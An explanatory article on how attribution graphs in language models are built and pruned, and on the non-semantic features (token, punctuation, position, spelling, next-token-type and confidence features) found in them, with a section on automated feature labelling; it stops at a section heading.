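# Which features dominate attribution circuits in language models, and how to interpret the non-semantic ones

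## What is an attribution graph, and when is a feature non-semantic?

An attribution graph is a diagram of a language model's computation on a single prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, internal signals that the prompt activates, and candidate next words. Each arrow has a number that measures how strongly one node raises or lowers another's value. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the method's current form, and other groups have since rebuilt it for openly available models.

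Some of the signals in these graphs are about familiar subjects, such as Texas or basketball. Others respond to a preposition, to text inside an acronym, or to the fact that the next word should begin with a D. To judge which kind contributes more, it helps to know what counts as a signal in a graph and how its contribution is measured.

### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model cuts text into tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and a few special characters. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and that vector starts off a running total at the token's position, the residual stream. Each layer of the model then adds to the total in two steps. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write them, for layer $l$ and position $t$, as

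$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

The first step is attention, which moves information between positions. Each attention head $h$ has a pattern, which sets how much weight a position gives to each earlier one, and a fixed linear map, which determines what gets copied. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time, passing that position's vector through a set of neurons. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

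Each step adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any point is the sum of everything earlier steps added. We can then ask how much each contribution affects later steps.

### Features in place of neurons

Neurons are hard to use as the units of such a diagram because most are polysemantic, meaning that each one fires on many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. In *circuit-tracer*, the paper behind the main open-source library for these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is really active.

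Researchers get around this by training a second, much wider network on the model's own activity, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero most of the time. Its units are the features. A transcoder is a network of this kind that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the same layer's input, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues trained, one transcoder per layer, the equations are short:

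$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, determines how strongly a given input activates it. The feature adds its decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$, to the output, scaled by that activation. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations.

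Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature takes its input at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

where JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over the decoders of all layers up to that point:

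$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The attraction is shorter graphs. When an ordinary model amplifies the same signal layer after layer, per-layer transcoders show a chain of near-identical features, and a CLT can fold the chain into one feature. (The folding may also distort the picture, since the original model really does the work in several steps.)

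Even a large dictionary is an approximation. The biggest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a harder test on their 18-layer research model, they replaced the outputs of all the MLPs at once with a CLT's reconstructions. The most likely next token stayed the same for about half of a set of prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions.

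### From a dictionary to a graph

A substitute that agrees with the model half the time is too inaccurate to explain any particular output. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly on that prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values in the original model, then add back the difference between the original MLP outputs and the substitute's reconstruction of them.

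The method freezes the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalization steps (which rescale the residual stream before each layer) at the values the original model computed on the prompt. With these fixed, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear. The method also adds back the gap between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and position, representing each gap as an error node.

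Error nodes represent whatever the dictionary has no feature for. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. This may be tolerable on ordinary prompts. But when Ameisen and colleagues scrambled a request for malware with erratic capitals, nearly all the nodes over the prompt's tokens were error nodes, and they could not trace the origin of the model's refusal. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe error nodes as "simply too prevalent" in many graphs. An error node has no description, so it is neither semantic nor non-semantic. Any statement about the mix of features in a circuit therefore covers only the part of the computation that the dictionary captures.

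The nodes of the finished graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features (one node for each feature at each position), the error nodes and a handful of output logits. Hanna and colleagues take the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer already make up 95% of the probability. The arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, so called because the original network contains no such connection as a single parameter. It measures how far the source's decoder vectors, after travelling through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, line up with the target's encoder vector:

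$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}$$

The matrix $J$ stands for all the linear routes between the two places, and the sum appears because a CLT feature contributes at several layers on the way. In the simplest case, with both features at the same position, one transcoder per layer and no attention in between, $J$ drops out and the weight is a dot product of two vectors. If that product is 0.5, the arrow carries 2 on a prompt where the source's activation is 4, and 0.5 on a prompt where it is 1. Dunefsky and colleagues valued this separation between a factor that depends on the prompt and one that does not. The separation is less clean when attention is involved, because the routes then also depend on the prompt's attention patterns.

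The arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so the graph gives a full account of why each active feature is active, with one large exception. It takes for granted where the model attended. A feature may matter because it makes a later position look back at a certain word, and no arrow will record that. (Later work extends attribution to the attention patterns themselves.)

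### Influence and pruning

A direct arrow to the output tells only part of a node's importance, since a feature can act through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute influence, the share of the output's attribution that flows through a node along all paths together. An invented graph with four nodes shows how. It has one token T, two features F and G, and one output logit L, with these arrows:

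| Target | Arrows into it | After taking absolute values and dividing by their sum |
|---|---|---|
| F | T: 5 | T: 1.0 |
| G | T: 2, F: 2 | T: 0.5, F: 0.5 |
| L | T: 3, F: −1, G: 6 | T: 0.3, F: 0.1, G: 0.6 |

The right-hand column says what fraction of each node's direct input came from where. The strength of a path is the product of the fractions along it. G reaches L only directly, so its influence is 0.6. F reaches L directly with 0.1 and through G with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which makes 0.4. Everything starts from the token, and T duly comes out at 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.0. For a real graph, one puts the normalised fractions in a matrix $A$ with targets as rows and sources as columns. Paths of two steps are then in $A^2$, paths of three steps in $A^3$, and the sum over all of them is

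$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The output logit's row of $B$ lists every node's influence on that logit. With several logits, the influences are the average of their rows, weighted by probability.

Influence is computed from absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a node raises or lowers the logit. For example, F lowers the logit through its direct arrow and raises it through G, and both paths add to F's influence. High influence means only that much of the attribution passes through a node.

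Pruning then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they hold 80% of the summed influence. In the example, the sum is 2.0, of which T has 50%, G 30% and F 20%. T and G together reach exactly 80%, so pruning removes F. A similar pass prunes the arrows. It scores each arrow by multiplying its fraction by the influence of the node it points to, then keeps the highest-scoring arrows until they hold 98% of the total score. In the example, it keeps all three remaining arrows.

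Summed influence exceeds the attribution there is to explain, because a path through several nodes counts once at each. The pruned graph therefore doesn't necessarily explain 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues score the pruned graph in two ways, both of which count pruned nodes as error. The replacement score is the share of the output's attribution that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through error. In the example it falls from 1 to 0.6, because 0.4 ran through F. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error, and averages these shares weighted by influence.

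Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning with their default settings cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold, while reducing the explained behaviour by about 20%. On one prompt, an acronym for an invented security group, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, and the default of 80% left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. They call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to make the graphs readable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) still prune to 80% of node influence, and to 98% and 95% of edge influence respectively.

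To test whether influence measures what matters in the real model, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and recorded how far the model's output distribution moved. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct arrows did, and the direct arrows predicted it better than activation alone. Between pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72, which is high enough to trust the overall ranking but not any single entry in it. They also keep attention patterns fixed when they perturb a model, so these tests, like the graphs, miss effects that come from changes in attention.

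A pruned graph is still too large for a person to take in. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, usually gives a graph of 600 to 5,000 features. A person therefore selects the features that seem to matter and groups those with the same apparent role into supernodes. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Birardi and Paulo's graph had 1,182 features, while the public hand-made diagram for the same prompt has 21, in five supernodes, with a replacement score of 0.30. The diagrams that circulate are hand-made ones like this, and Ameisen and colleagues say theirs often omit parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features for "this is a math problem". Format and context features are likely to be dropped at this stage, after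 the algorithm has finished. The prompts are also selected. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion study on Claude 3.5 Haiku, got satisfying insight from about a quarter of those they tried.

### An acronym, feature by feature

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model continued with the single token "DAG". The group is made up, so the model could not have recalled its acronym from memory. It had to take the initials of the right words, in order, and leave out the "N" already in the prompt.

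The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path starts with features that identify the word. Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one supernode because all three have arrows to the same set of later nodes. Attention heads then carry information from the word to the last position of the prompt, where the MLPs amplify it into features for a letter in a particular place. An underscore in a feature's label stands for an unspecified letter. "Say D_" promotes tokens that begin with D, and "say _A" promotes tokens with A as the second letter. Further along the path from "Analytics", "say _A" feeds "say DA_", which feeds "say DAG", which raises the logit. These later features are in layer 13 and beyond.

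Besides the three paths, the graph has features that represent the context. One group is active inside acronyms generally, another on an N at the start of an acronym, and both have positive arrows to the output. These features affect whether the model writes an acronym at all and whether it continues from an N, but they carry no information about which letters to write.

Ameisen and colleagues flipped the sign of the features for one word and got the results expected from the arrows. The letter features for that word became less active, and so did "say DA_" when the word was "Digital" or "Analytics".

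The word "National" has minimal influence on the output, though a person doing the same task would have to notice that its initial was already there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, for example by helping it skip the first word and start from the second. The graph cannot test this guess because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. Low influence in a graph is therefore weak evidence that a word, or a feature on it, does nothing.

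### Two ways to sort features

Ameisen and colleagues sort features by whether their inputs or their outputs are easier to describe. Input features, which are common in early layers, are best described by the text that activates them. Output features, which are common in late layers, are best described by the tokens they promote and usually have labels of the form "say X". In the acronym graph, the features on "Digital" are input features and "say D_" is an output feature. Many features in the middle layers fit neither description well, so a reader of the graph has to label them using a combination of their contexts, their effects on the output and their neighbours.

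A feature is semantic if its best description names an entity, topic, fact or concept. It is non-semantic if its best description names form or function: syntax, formatting, position, spelling, or the type of token expected next. "In an acronym" and "say DAG" are both non-semantic, as are most features in the graph except those for the words.

It is tempting to run the two distinctions together, with meaning on the input side and mere mechanics on the output side. They cross, and each combination has clear cases:

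| | Input feature | Output feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic** | active on "Michael Jordan" | "say Austin" |
| **Non-semantic** | active at the end of a plural noun subject | "say D_" |

Ameisen and colleagues found the Michael Jordan feature in their graph for a prompt about his sport. Lindsey and colleagues found the "say Austin" feature when they traced the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and colleagues found the plural-subject feature in Gemma-2-2B, on a sentence that begins "The keys on the cabinet", where the model must choose between "is" and "are".

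The tokens on which a feature fires also don't determine whether it is semantic. Birardi and Paulo divide tokens into functional ones, such as articles, prepositions and forms of "to be", and semantic ones, which carry content. One of their features is active on "is", "the" and "as", and on a single prompt it looks like a detector for "is". Over several prompts, it fires just before the word "capital", and they label it "Say (capital)". Classifying this feature by its active tokens would place it under grammar, even though the word it promotes belongs under geography.

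Features that promote a whole category are even harder to classify. The hand-made Dallas diagram has a supernode labeled "capital cities / say a capital city", which is semantic because a capital city is a concept, but also non-semantic because it is a type of next token. Some evidence supports the non-semantic reading. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "say a capital" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered with something other than a capital, whereas inhibiting the Dallas features produced the capitals of other states. The "say a capital" features thus seem to determine the kind of answer, while other features determine which city. But recognizing a capital takes world knowledge in a way that recognizing a noun or a closing bracket does not, so either classification is defensible. The choice matters a good deal in a small diagram like this one, because it has only five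 supernodes and another of them, "preposition followed by place name", is just as mixed.

Some spelling-related features are also hard to classify. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, whose strongest input tokens are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They interpret it as a feature for Polish surnames, which would make it semantic, but it responds to a set of word endings. The features on "Digital" are described by the word and its uses, so they count as semantic, though barely, yet the acronym circuit uses only the information that the word starts with a D. A description summarizes what a feature does across a large body of text, and a circuit may use only a small part of that on any one prompt.

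## What kinds of non-semantic features have been found?

Non-semantic features fall into a fairly small number of kinds that recur across models. Researchers have found them with both transcoders and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but only transcoder features are nodes in an attribution graph. An SAE has the same parts as a transcoder, but it learns to reproduce its own input. An SAE trained on the residual stream shows what the stream contains at one layer, whether that came from an MLP, an attention head or the token itself. An SAE feature for sentence position therefore shows that the model has this information, but not that an MLP computed it.

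The table gives the typical case of each kind.

| Kind | Active on | Effect on the output | Layers | Found with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token and word-piece detectors | one token, its variants, or a pair of tokens | mostly through later features | early | transcoders |
| Punctuation and formatting | full stops, line breaks, ends of clauses | mostly through later features | mostly early | transcoders |
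| Position | a certain distance from the start of a line, sentence, paragraph or text | where a line breaks, perhaps where a sentence ends | early for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the whole text | both |
| Part of speech | nouns, verbs and other content words, or subjects | grammatical agreement, among other things | early | both |
| Spelling | tokens with certain letters, or places where such a token is due | tokens with those letters | mostly late | both |
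| Type of the next token | places where a number, a sport or a place name is due | every token of that type | mostly late | transcoders |
| Confidence | places where the model has a strong favourite | a flatter or sharper distribution | late | both, and single neurons |

### Tokens, word pairs and punctuation

The simplest features respond to one token or a few variants of it. They usually affect the output only through later features, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues saw first-layer features for the "=" sign in arithmetic problems directly promote simple numbers as the next token.

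Some features detect pairs of tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and picked the transcoder feature that best predicted each one. In 75.6% of cases, the feature's strongest activation was on the phrase itself. The figure was close to zero for single MLP neurons, even though the best neurons predicted the phrases almost perfectly, with a mean score of 0.988 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A unit can therefore predict a phrase very well without being a detector for it. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such word pairs and how far these features are an artifact of the transcoder.

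A token detector can also have a label that sounds semantic. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), in which a language model writes the feature descriptions, lists a feature called "capital (economics)". It fires mostly on the word "capital", and its strongest examples come from texts about economics and society. The same graph contains a feature for Texas and another that promotes the names of capital cities, which suggests that the prompt was about the capital of a state. If so, the "capital (economics)" feature served as a word detector, and the economic meaning in its label was irrelevant.

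Punctuation features are numerous and look much alike. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists at least eight features under "Punctuations", and most of their descriptions are variations on "sentence-final periods". One also covers commas, parentheses and short function words at clause boundaries, and another fires on a full stop especially when an explanation or a transition such as "In addition" follows. The others may be near-duplicates, or they may have different functions that the descriptions are too coarse to distinguish. Transcoder graphs for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, also contain features for the end of a clause.

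But a feature that is active on punctuation can represent something unrelated to it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for harmful requests were active on the line breaks after the user's message. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words of the second line were active on the line break before that line. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model stores important information at such tokens.

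### The type of the next token

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a feature labelled "say capital city" that fires on words such as "in", "from" and "the" when a location follows. It promotes Washington, Beijing, Canberra and the fragment "berra". Like the "say a capital" group in the Dallas diagram, it is on the border between semantic and non-semantic.

Numbers are a cleaner example. On addition prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found many features that raise the probability of numbers in general. These belong to the "boring" but necessary parts of a graph. Without them the model might not produce a number, but they don't help determine which number it produces. Similarly, in the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues found that the words "plays" and "sport" activate "say a sport" features, which promote basketball and football alike. The preference for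 basketball over football comes from the path that starts at Jordan's name.

Some features promote a range of numbers, rather than all numbers or a single answer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a cross-layer transcoder graph for GPT-2 on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is greater than 11. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that one feature fires only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and that it suppresses smaller numbers and promotes larger ones. Other features promote large numbers whatever the starting year, which is right more often than chance but often wrong.

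### Features that are active much of the time

The features described so far are sparse, which the training penalty encourages. Dictionaries also contain dense features, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. They are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and some researchers have tried to remove them by adding another penalty during training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* ("latent" means feature), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked whether dense features are training noise or reflect something in the model. They mainly studied residual-stream SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features per layer, and counted a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

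In their main test, they trained an SAE on layer 25, the model's last, and found the subspace spanned by its dense features, meaning every direction that combining their vectors can produce. They removed this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If dense features were a by-product of training, the new SAE should have learned some too, but it learned almost none. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse features instead, and the SAE trained on those activations still had plenty of dense features. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't remove the dense features, and their number stabilized within about the first 100,000 steps.

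So the density comes from the residual stream. But the retraining test can't show whether each dense feature corresponds to something the model uses as a unit, because features that are nearly always on together can be mixed in many ways that reconstruct the activations equally well. Sun and colleagues accept that an SAE may find the right subspace but the wrong directions within it. They also suspect that some dense features are noisy blends of sparse ones.

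The geometry offers a clue to what the features do. Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so a quantity that varies in both directions along a line needs two features, one for each direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each feature $i$ the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\big(W_{enc}^{(i)}, W_{enc}^{(j)}\big)\cdot \cos\big(W_{dec}^{(i)}, W_{dec}^{(j)}\big)$$

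which is close to 1 when some other feature has nearly opposite encoder and decoder vectors, since two cosines near −1 multiply to nearly 1. (Two identical features would score the same, but they found no such duplicates.) Most features active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The trend also appears in GPT-2 and in SAEs with a different activation function.

They then sorted the dense features into six classes, using an automatic test for each:

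| Class | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation stronger than 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, text position throughout |
| Context-binding | when steering changes the topic of a continuation, it does so in the predicted direction more than 75% of the time | middle layers |
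| Nullspace | over 20% of the encoder vector lies in the ten directions with the least effect on the logits | last layers |
| Alphabet | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or suppresses most, begin with the same character | dense only in the final layer |
| Meaningful-word | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with a score above 0.75 | early layers |
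| PCA | cosine above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most | typically one opposed pair |

The position features track more than the punctuation that the test uses. One paragraph feature in layer 5 was unaffected when Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks into a text, so it seems to track real paragraphs rather than newline characters. Transcoders also have position features, but the documented ones track the character count within a line. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found features that peak at particular character counts and together let the model predict where the line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B and found eight with a clean peak. Seven of them vary with the character count in much the same way as a single MLP neuron.

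For the meaningful-word class, Sun and colleagues compared SAE activations with the part-of-speech tags in 10,000 sentences of the Brown Corpus, a hand-tagged collection of American English. Categories such as "verb" or "preposition" predicted the features poorly. Many early-layer features reached a score of about 0.8 only after nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were merged into one category. The fit is still loose. For example, one layer-2 feature fires on meaningful words, but its opposite fires on both function words and proper nouns, which the merged category counts as meaningful. The transcoder feature for plural subjects in Gemma-2-2B is far more specific than any feature in this class.

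Unlike the other non-semantic features, context-binding features seem to carry content, but that content changes from one text to another. They stay active over long stretches of text. In one text about a casino, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about the casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether such features matter, Sun and colleagues had the model continue a passage, and then continue again while they pushed its activations towards one feature of the pair or the other. A second language model judged which feature's phrases from that passage each continuation resembled. For this pair, 4% of the verdicts were "unclear", compared with 71% when the judge saw phrases from other passages instead.

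Sun and colleagues suggest that these features work like registers, which hold whatever topic is current. If so, the best description of such a feature would name a role rather than a topic, making it non-semantic. But they can't rule out that each feature has a constant meaning too abstract for anyone to name, which would make it semantic.

The PCA class is the least explanatory. One pair of features reconstructs most of the direction in which the activations vary most, and neither feature has an obvious meaning. Other dense features don't cover the next few directions of high variance.

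The mix of classes changes with depth. Early layers have mostly position and word-class features, middle layers have more conceptual ones, and the final layers have features that act on the output. The number of dense features is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace spanned by these dense features, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both.

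The six classes together cover less than half of the dense features. Coverage seems to be best in layer 25, where nullspace features make up 40% of the dense ones and alphabet features 20%. Sun and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement, and when a feature passes two tests, they put it in the class whose test they trust more. The classes are useful as a list of what dense features can do, but the proportions are less reliable. The proportions also come from residual-stream features, so they don't carry over to the nodes of an attribution graph.

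### Letters and rhymes

Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet features in layer 25, the model's last layer. These features concern the first letter of the next token, not the current one, and 21 of them are dense. One is active on 16% of all tokens, and of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R. Others are narrower, such as one for tokens that begin with "br", which is active on 0.6% of tokens.

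Transcoder graphs contain both input and output features for letters. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues describe input features such as "begins with the letter A" and "contains the letter i", which appear especially, though not only, when a word's spelling or sound matters to the task. The "say _A" features in the acronym graph are output features.

Some features represent the sounds at the ends of words, which the model needs for rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a couplet, and the first line ended in "grab it". Features active over "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et", which in turn activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". Another group of features promoted words containing the "ab" sound of "grab". Neither group alone narrows the choice to one word, but few words fit both.

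In smaller models, the fit is often worse. For a rhyme with "bent", the joint review reports dedicated features for words ending in "-ent", but also features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". Most "-en" words don't rhyme with "bent", nor do "-es" words. Lindsey and colleagues leave open two explanations. The model may really add up several rough rules until the right word scores highest. Or the mismatch may come from the transcoder through feature splitting, in which a dictionary uses several features to represent one thing in the model.

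Splitting is a good explanation for some letter features. Sun and colleagues use it to explain the alphabet features, which include both "b" and "br", perhaps because some letter combinations are frequent enough to have their own feature. It fits "bent" less well, because splitting usually produces narrower versions of the original feature, whereas "-nt" is broader than the rhyme and "-es" misses it. This is some evidence that the model uses rough rules. But a transcoder could also approximate one exact signal by combining several features that fit it badly, and the graph would look the same.

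The GPT-2 graph for the war prompt raises the same doubt. One of its features promotes even numbers after an odd starting year, which doesn't help find a later year. One test would be to train a second transcoder from a different random initialization and see whether the "-es" feature reappears in the same role. If it didn't, the rough rule would probably come from the transcoder rather than the model.

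### Changing confidence without changing the answer

Some features fire just before the model produces a particular token and lower that token's logit. Lindsey and colleagues often found such features in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Dallas graph has one that suppresses "Austin" alongside the features that promote it. A similar feature in the couplet suppresses "rabbit" but promotes the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate confidence, but they don't know the features' exact role or why they are so common.

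A feature can also change the model's confidence without favouring or opposing any token. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Suppose that the stream has length 1 and gives three candidate tokens logits of 3, 1 and 0. Now a feature adds a vector of length √3, at right angles to everything the logits depend on. The stream's length becomes √(1 + 3) = 2. The part that matters for the logits hasn't changed, but the model now divides it by 2 instead of 1, so every logit is halved. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

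| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 3, 1, 0 | 84%, 11%, 4% | 0.76 bits |
| With the feature | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 63%, 23%, 14% | 1.31 bits |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and here it rises by more than 70%. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, so the most likely token does not change.

Some neurons in language models affect the output mainly through normalization. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied final-layer neurons that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 small, the outputs of these "entropy neurons" lie almost entirely in about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, and those directions have almost no effect on the logits. To check that the neurons work through normalization, the researchers set each one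 to its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the normalization free to respond and once with it held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect.

The effect is strongest when the model is very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again, which makes the second half easy to predict. During the repeat, they capped one entropy neuron at its average from the first half, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. They call this a hedging mechanism. They also found neurons that change confidence by moving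 the predictions towards or away from each token's frequency in the training text. Unlike entropy neurons, these act on the logits directly.

The nullspace features found by Sun and colleagues are the SAE counterpart of entropy neurons. Removing the direction of one such feature from the residual stream changed prediction entropy far more than removing any of 50 random features. The change was much smaller when the normalization was frozen. Other nullspace features had hardly any effect on entropy, so the class probably includes features with other functions.

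Attribution graphs are poorly suited to showing this mechanism because they also freeze the normalization denominators. In the example above, the graph would fix the denominator at 2, so removing the feature would leave the logits at 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The feature's arrow to every logit would therefore have zero weight, and pruning would probably remove the feature. The features that suppress "Austin" and "rabbit" do appear in graphs because they act on a logit directly.

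Transcoders may well have features for entropy neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in late layers, over half of transcoder feature activations come from features whose encoder and decoder closely match a single neuron. But an attribution graph would assign little influence even to a perfect copy of an entropy neuron, however much it changed the model's confidence.

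## How is a single feature labelled, and where do the labels fail?

The kinds of feature described so far are based on labels, and a dictionary with millions of features is too large to label by hand. Researchers therefore have a language model describe each feature, then score how well the description predicts the feature's behaviour. This practice, called auto-interpretation, sometimes mislabels a spelling feature as a topic or a topic feature as grammar, which changes what a circuit seems to contain.

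### Describing a feature and scoring the description

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline that other groups have since adopted. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they showed an explainer model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and had it write a short description. A scorer, also a language model, then used the description to predict where the feature fires.

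Two of their tests are now common. In detection, the scorer takes whole excerpts and returns 1 for those it predicts will activate the feature and 0 for the rest. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer returns 1 if they fit the description.

An invented feature shows how the scores work. It fires on the word "at", but only when a clock time follows, as in "at 5 p.m." The explainer has missed the clock time and written "the preposition 'at'". Each test has ten excerpts:

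| Test | The other five excerpts | Correct on the five true cases | Correct on the other five | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | random text, two with an unrelated "at" | 5 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Fuzzing | marks on the wrong words | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Detection with harder excerpts | all contain "at", none a clock time | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The description does well on both standard tests even though it omits the only thing that separates this feature from a plain word detector. The mistake shows up only when the excerpts are chosen to contain the same word. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random excerpts can't show whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in certain contexts.

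A real feature from their study, in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, has the same problem. Its description refers to verbs that link a subject to additional information, and the feature fires on the "is" in phrases such as "this is needed". The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right tokens when they were marked, but it couldn't predict which of the many sentences containing such a verb would activate the feature. A large gap between the two scores therefore suggests that a description identifies the token but misses the context.

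Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored SAE features from two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then calculated the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). When they only drew different activating examples from the same corpus, the share for detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. When they only paraphrased the descriptions, the shares were 0.82 and 0.93 for detection but 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. Fuzzing therefore depends more on wording than a sound test should, although Paulo and colleagues had found that it agreed with human ratings better than their other tests did.

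Average scores barely changed, and in the smaller model mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. Auto-interpretation scores are therefore more reliable for a whole dictionary than for one feature, but someone reading a circuit depends on the labels of a few dozen particular features.

### When the excerpts mislead

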